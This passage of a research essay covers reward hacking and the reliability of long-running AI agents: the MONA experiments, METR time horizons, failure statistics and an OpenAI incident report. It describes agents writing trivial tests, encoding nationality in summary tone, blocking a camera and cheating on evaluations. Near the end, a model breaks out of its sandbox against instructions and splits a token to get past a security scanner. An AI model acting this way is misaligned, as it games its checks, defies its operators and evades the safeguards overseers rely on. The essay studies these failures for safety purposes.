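In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinary agent's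 measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

The researchers had prompted the model to be a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They acknowledge that this probably affects what the model explores and learns.

The same model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. The applicant's nationality predicts the correct decision in every case, and the sign of their cash flow predicts it in 70% of cases. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for an error, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

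Over five random seeds, the MONA agent came close to this limit and the ordinary agent exceeded it, although the monitor's penalties were negligible for both (below 0.002 on a 0-to-1 scale). The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, who are always rejected in the data, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

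The monitor had little effect on this outcome. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid the information in the tone of the summary. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

An agent on a 4 × 4 grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. The researchers varied the optimisation horizon from 1 step to the full 50. Agents with a one-step horizon did not learn to block the camera, and blocking became more common as the horizon grew.

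The researchers also varied the quality of the approval, which they computed from a policy that behaves as intended, by adding random noise. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when the approval was noisier or absent, but with noisy approval, some horizon still gave good performance without hacking. In a version where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons remained safe. A safe horizon therefore depends on how many steps the hack takes, which developers usually won't know in advance.

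Ten runs of each method with PPO showed the same difference between the methods. MONA also trained the camera-blocking habit out of an agent that started with it, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

### What MONA leaves open

According to the paper, MONA is not guaranteed to prevent multi-step hacks, even if training works perfectly. An agent may take the first steps of a hack because they happen to earn immediate reward, and then be close enough to complete it. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring a higher total reward. In one small example, a one-step agent ends with a return of 91 and a two-step agent with −91. MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that contains the expected test outputs. A model may also pursue long-term strategies for reasons that its reinforcement learning neither created nor removed.

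Overseers who base their approval on how plans turn out may reintroduce the incentive that MONA removes. In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the episode and based the approval on the result. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality, and the hacking returned. This is a problem for preventing late failures, because people often learn that an action is dangerous from its outcomes.

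A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion. The agents sometimes explored collusion, for example by hiding their price limits in their bids, but they always went back to competing. The researchers attribute this to the longer episodes and to two agents learning at once. Training over a longer horizon evidently doesn't ensure that an agent finds the hack that the horizon makes worthwhile.

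*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduces and extends the camera environment to study how far the approval can depend on outcomes before MONA's protection fails. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists MONA as a way to address deception in agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also finds the gap between measured reward and hidden safety, in another set of gridworlds. Training language models directly on the reward reliably raised the reward but did not improve safety, and sometimes reduced it. The paper suggests that better exploration and credit assignment alone may not solve the problem. This fits the MONA results, where optimising a faulty reward more effectively made the ordinary agent worse.

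### An experiment with a rare, late failure

None of these experiments tests a rare, severe loss that comes long after the action that caused it. The missed deadlines in TimedTSP are common and often come early, and the hacks in the MONA environments bring extra reward instead of a later loss. An experiment using the shortcut from the earlier sections could test this directly.

At the start of each run, the agent would choose whether to take the shortcut, then carry on with ordinary work until after the loss was due. The experimenter would vary γ and the delay. An agent that optimised its objective perfectly would choose as follows.

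| Delay (steps) | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 1,000 | Takes it | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 10,000 | Takes it | Takes it | Refuses | Refuses |

The table distinguishes two kinds of failure. If a trained agent takes the shortcut where the table entry is "takes it", the objective is at fault. If it takes the shortcut where the entry is "refuses", training has failed to optimise the objective. The variance explanation predicts more failures of the second kind as γ approaches one.

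A control group would face a certain loss of 10,000 instead of a 1% chance of losing 1,000,000. The expected loss is the same, so the table doesn't change, but the noise from the rare disaster disappears. If the control agents learn to refuse the shortcut and the others don't, the others failed to learn because the loss is rare. The experimenter would have to leave the rewards unclipped, since some game-playing set-ups cut every loss to −1. The experimenter could evaluate the agents without waiting for disasters, because the failure probability is 1% of the rate at which the agent takes the shortcut.

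The same design would work for a language-model agent that handles a long series of software tasks. Early on, the agent could save a turn by skipping a backup, at a small risk of losing data that it needs 100 turns later. Some agents would train with ordinary reinforcement learning at different values of γ, and others with MONA. Half of the MONA agents would have an overseer who knows about the risk to the data, and half would have one who doesn't. Comparing the two halves would show how much of MONA's protection against late failures depends on the overseer's foresight.

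## What tests and records of long-running AI agents show

Nobody has an exact model of a commercial AI agent together with the computers, files and people it deals with, so evidence about how such agents fail has to come from test runs and incidents during use. Both sources are weakest for failures that are rare and come late.

### Test runs without a failure

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent n times under deployment conditions and sees no failure. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1−p)^n. Setting it to 5% gives the largest p that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

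p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. A hundred runs without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of 3%, and lowering that bound to one in a million requires about three million runs without a failure. If each run lasts 16 hours, that is about 5,500 years of running time, which the evaluator would have to spread over many copies of the agent.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that thinks the harm of one crash by its self-driving car outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company should deploy the car only if it crashes less than once per 100 million miles. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would have to drive the car about 300 million miles without a crash.

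Each run must also last long enough for the failure to appear. An evaluator can make up for short runs by doing more of them only if the hazard is constant. Suppose the hazard rises during a run and equals 10^-8 × t at step t. A run of 100 steps then fails with probability 0.005%, and a run of 10,000 steps with probability 39%. An evaluator who uses three million steps on 30,000 short runs has a 22% chance of seeing no failures. If she sees none and assumes a constant hazard, she will conclude that at most 1% of 10,000-step runs fail. If she uses the same number of steps on 300 long runs, she can expect about 118 failures.

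The bound also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. If an agent can recognise tests and has a reason to pass them, as Cohen and colleagues fear, more test runs do not help.

### Requirements that no finite test can settle

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove a more general limit in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They consider a learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities and is trying to obey a rule written in linear temporal logic (LTL), such as "never enter a failure state". A useful guarantee would be that after some finite number of observations, the learner will, with a chosen level of confidence, have a policy whose probability of obeying the rule is within a chosen margin of the best possible. Such a guarantee exists exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run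 obeys the rule. It is therefore possible for "stay safe for 10,000 steps" but not for "never enter a failure state".

Two small environments show why. In each, the agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and usually nothing happens. In the first environment, each press of button 1 has a tiny probability p of taking the agent to a permanent safe state, and each press of button 2 has the same probability of taking it to a failure state. In the second environment, the buttons are swapped. An agent that always presses the safe button never fails, and one that always presses the other is certain to fail eventually.

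The learner can tell the environments apart only by seeing one of the rare transitions. In N attempts, the chance of that is at most 1 − (1−p)^N, which is about 0.1% for p = 10^-9 and a million attempts. Otherwise it has to guess, and is right half the time. More attempts would help for this value of p, but for any N, a small enough p makes the learner unlikely to see a rare transition. The proof also covers learners with a simulator that can start from any state.

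A discounted objective avoids the problem because it gives such rare transitions almost no weight. At γ = 0.99 and p = 10^-9, the failure has a discounted weight of about one in ten million even if the agent always presses the wrong button, so the learner doesn't need to identify that button. A limit on failures within 10,000 steps is also easy to meet, because always pressing the wrong button causes a failure in that time with a probability of at most one in 100,000.

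Yang and colleagues list other ways to avoid the problem, including making further assumptions about the environment. For example, if an engineer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least one in a million, trying an action three million times will reveal any given transition with 95% probability. Such an assumption seems hard to justify for an agent on the open internet.

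### Searching for rare failures

An evaluator can find failures in fewer runs by concentrating on situations where failure is likely. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions of a run. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough training data, so they used data from earlier stages of its training, when it failed more often. Their method draws many starting conditions, picks the one with the highest predicted risk and runs the agent from there.

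The tests covered five agents in each of two simulated tasks. In a driving game, random testing needed a median of 1,000 episodes to find a collision, and the guided search needed 5. With a humanoid robot that had to stay standing, random testing needed 110,000 episodes to find a fall, and the guided search needed 33. By the 3/n rule, random testing would take about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fall, which is more than the 300,000 episodes the robot had trained for.

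The same predictor can help estimate the failure probability. Suppose one starting position in 1,000 is awkward, and the robot falls from awkward positions a tenth of the time and never from others. Its overall failure probability is 1 in 10,000, so random testing finds one fall per 10,000 episodes. A tester who uses only awkward positions finds one per 10 episodes and divides the observed rate by 1,000 to correct for the selection. Uesato and colleagues use a more gradual version, selecting riskier positions more often and weighting each result to cancel the bias.

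This correction is right on average as long as every dangerous position has some chance of being selected. But if the predictor misses one kind of danger, the tester will seldom try it, and most estimates will be too low. The method therefore depends on weaker agents failing in similar ways to the finished one, as the paper acknowledges. It reduces the number of runs needed but not their length, because each episode still has to last until the failure appears.

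### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of AI agents on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts typically take to do tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

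METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

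The result measures task difficulty rather than how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many copies of the agent could solve them in parallel.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so Time Horizon 1.1 can establish horizons only up to about that length. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended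 tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Newsroom America also notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is slow to confirm, as it always is when the main risk is a late failure.

Horizons below 16 hours are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cheating adds uncertainty as well. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited the test environment instead of solving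 the task, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

### From 50% to 99% success

A 50% success rate is too low for most work that could cause severe harm. The simplest way to estimate the horizon at higher reliability is to assume a constant hazard, here per hour of human task time. If H is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/H), and the longest task with success rate q is

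t = H × log₂(1/q)

For H = 16 hours and q = 0.99, t is about 14 minutes. One in a hundred tasks of that length would still fail.

This figure depends on the shape of the curve. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, so the success rate is 1/(1 + (t/H)^b), where t is task length, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls with length. The table compares a constant hazard with two illustrative values of b, all with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

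| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, b = 1 | Logistic, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 58 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

We can therefore infer little about 99% reliability from the 50% horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be sensitive to broken tasks. If 1% of the tasks are impossible because of a design mistake, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

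METR's own results count against a constant hazard shared by all tasks. METR tested an agent based on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks had the same hazard per hour and METR ran each task six times, fewer than 7% would show six successes or six failures. Most of the variation is therefore between tasks. For many tasks, a 50% success rate means that the evaluator doesn't know in advance whether the agent can do the task, and running it again won't help.

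Differences in hazard between tasks also change how success falls with length. If the hazard follows an exponential distribution across tasks, the average success rate is 1/(1 + t/H), which is the same formula as hyperbolic discounting and METR's logistic curve with b = 1. Success then falls faster for short tasks than it would under a constant hazard, and more slowly for long ones, because the long tasks that agents complete are mostly those with a low hazard.

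OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete internal research tasks on their own, which allows a rough check. The last two columns of the table give success rates for the longer tasks, predicted from the rates on the shorter ones by assuming the longer tasks are twice as long.

| Month (2026) | 2–4 hours | 4–8 hours | Predicted, constant hazard | Predicted, varying hazard |
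|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 5% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 35% | 21% | 30% |

The varying hazard fits better in both months. This is weak evidence, because the longer tasks may be of a different kind. Success rates by type of work ranged from 25% for writing code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs, and a task that is mostly monitoring can be long and easy.

Success rates are also lower than METR's chart suggests. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long a real research task agents can do, partly because benchmarks favour tasks a program can score. If the hazard were constant, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would imply 99% success only on tasks of about two minutes.

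METR finds very similar trends for its 50% and 80% horizons, but this doesn't distinguish a constant hazard from the logistic curve. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, so both grow at the same rate. The logistic curve also predicts equal growth rates if b stays the same.

### Compounding errors and goal drift

An agent's reliability over long runs depends as much on recovering from errors as on accuracy at each step. If an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step and never corrects its errors, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. If it notices and corrects nine out of ten errors, its chance of completing 100 steps with no uncorrected error rises to 90%.

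Errors can also make later errors more likely or more serious. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor error early in a run can cascade into actions with large consequences, and they list monitoring agents for rare events as an open problem. Agents can also gradually stop pursuing the goal they were given, a related risk called goal drift. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) treat drift as a loss of coherence, in which an agent may forget earlier commitments, contradict itself or declare a half-finished job done.

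Drift can make the hazard rise during a run. An agent that follows a safety instruction for the first hour may have lost track of it by the tenth, and one-hour tests would miss this no matter how many were run. Extrapolating with a constant hazard overestimates the risk of failure on long tasks if hazards vary widely between tasks, and underestimates it if the agent's hazard grows during the run.

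Chen and colleagues report that the software that manages a model's tools, memory and retries often limits how long a task the model can complete. A reliability record may therefore no longer apply after a developer changes the memory system. Chen and colleagues also find that a pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks grow longer, so researchers increasingly examine the whole run.

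The survey leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks. There appears to be little research on that question. The initial search found 1,419 relevant papers, of which only 10 were mainly about why performance degrades, how reliability scales or how to oversee long-running agents. (A targeted search then added 128 papers, chiefly on these subjects.) One annotator sorted the papers, largely by automatic rules, so the count is approximate.

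### Failed tasks and harmful actions

In METR's data, an agent fails a task when its work doesn't meet the scoring criteria. Most such failures harm nobody. An agent that gives up after an hour and says so has failed, while one that completes the task by stealing a password may count as a success unless somebody notices. The hazard of failing a task can therefore fall while the hazard of causing severe harm rises.

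Suppose an agent fails half of its tasks, and one failure in 10,000 does severe harm. Over a million tasks, it does severe harm about 50 times. If its success rate rises to 99% and the share of harmful failures stays the same, it does so about once. But a more capable agent may also get wider permissions and find more ways around restrictions, so there is no reason to expect that share to stay the same. Capability tests can't show whether it does. METR (2026) states in its summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that it doesn't attempt to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties, that is, whether it acts as its developers intend.

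### OpenAI's long-running model

The most detailed public account of harmful actions in long runs is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). It describes an internal model that was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had earlier disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

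In one case, staff asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly, and told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which asked for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then published its work. Earlier models had given up at this point.

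In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained an authentication token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program was running, so that the scanner could not detect the whole token. It wrote in both its comments and its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

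OpenAI concludes that its earlier safeguards had two gaps. Its tests used shorter runs, which gave a model less opportunity to keep trying after an obstacle. Its controls judged actions one at a time, although a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve. The first gap also matters for the search method of Uesato and colleagues, which uses the failures of weaker agents to learn where a strong agent fails. Data from models that stopped at the sandbox's limits would have given little warning that another model would break out.

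The GitHub case also shows that the consequences of a run can outlast it. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The disclosure did little damage because the model had published a useful training technique. Closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if the model had published customer data.

During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. This is direct evidence that forgetting instructions is one cause of drift, although OpenAI gives no measurements.

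OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low in severity. One was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. Nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound on the failure probability from that report without the number and length of the runs. The replay is also a favourable test because the safeguards were designed after these incidents.

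No public evidence ties any of these incidents to a discount factor. OpenAI's account doesn't mention one or describe the rewards used to train the model. The incidents also differ from the late failures that discounting hides. In the GitHub case, the unwanted act was also the step that completed the task as the model understood it, so the benefit and the harm came at the same time. If the reward counted only completed tasks, breaking out of the sandbox would have been attractive at any γ high enough to make an hour's search worthwhile, and a higher γ would not have discouraged it. Conflicting instructions, poor memory of earlier instructions and a reward that ignored how the model reached its goal would each explain part of what happened, but the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.
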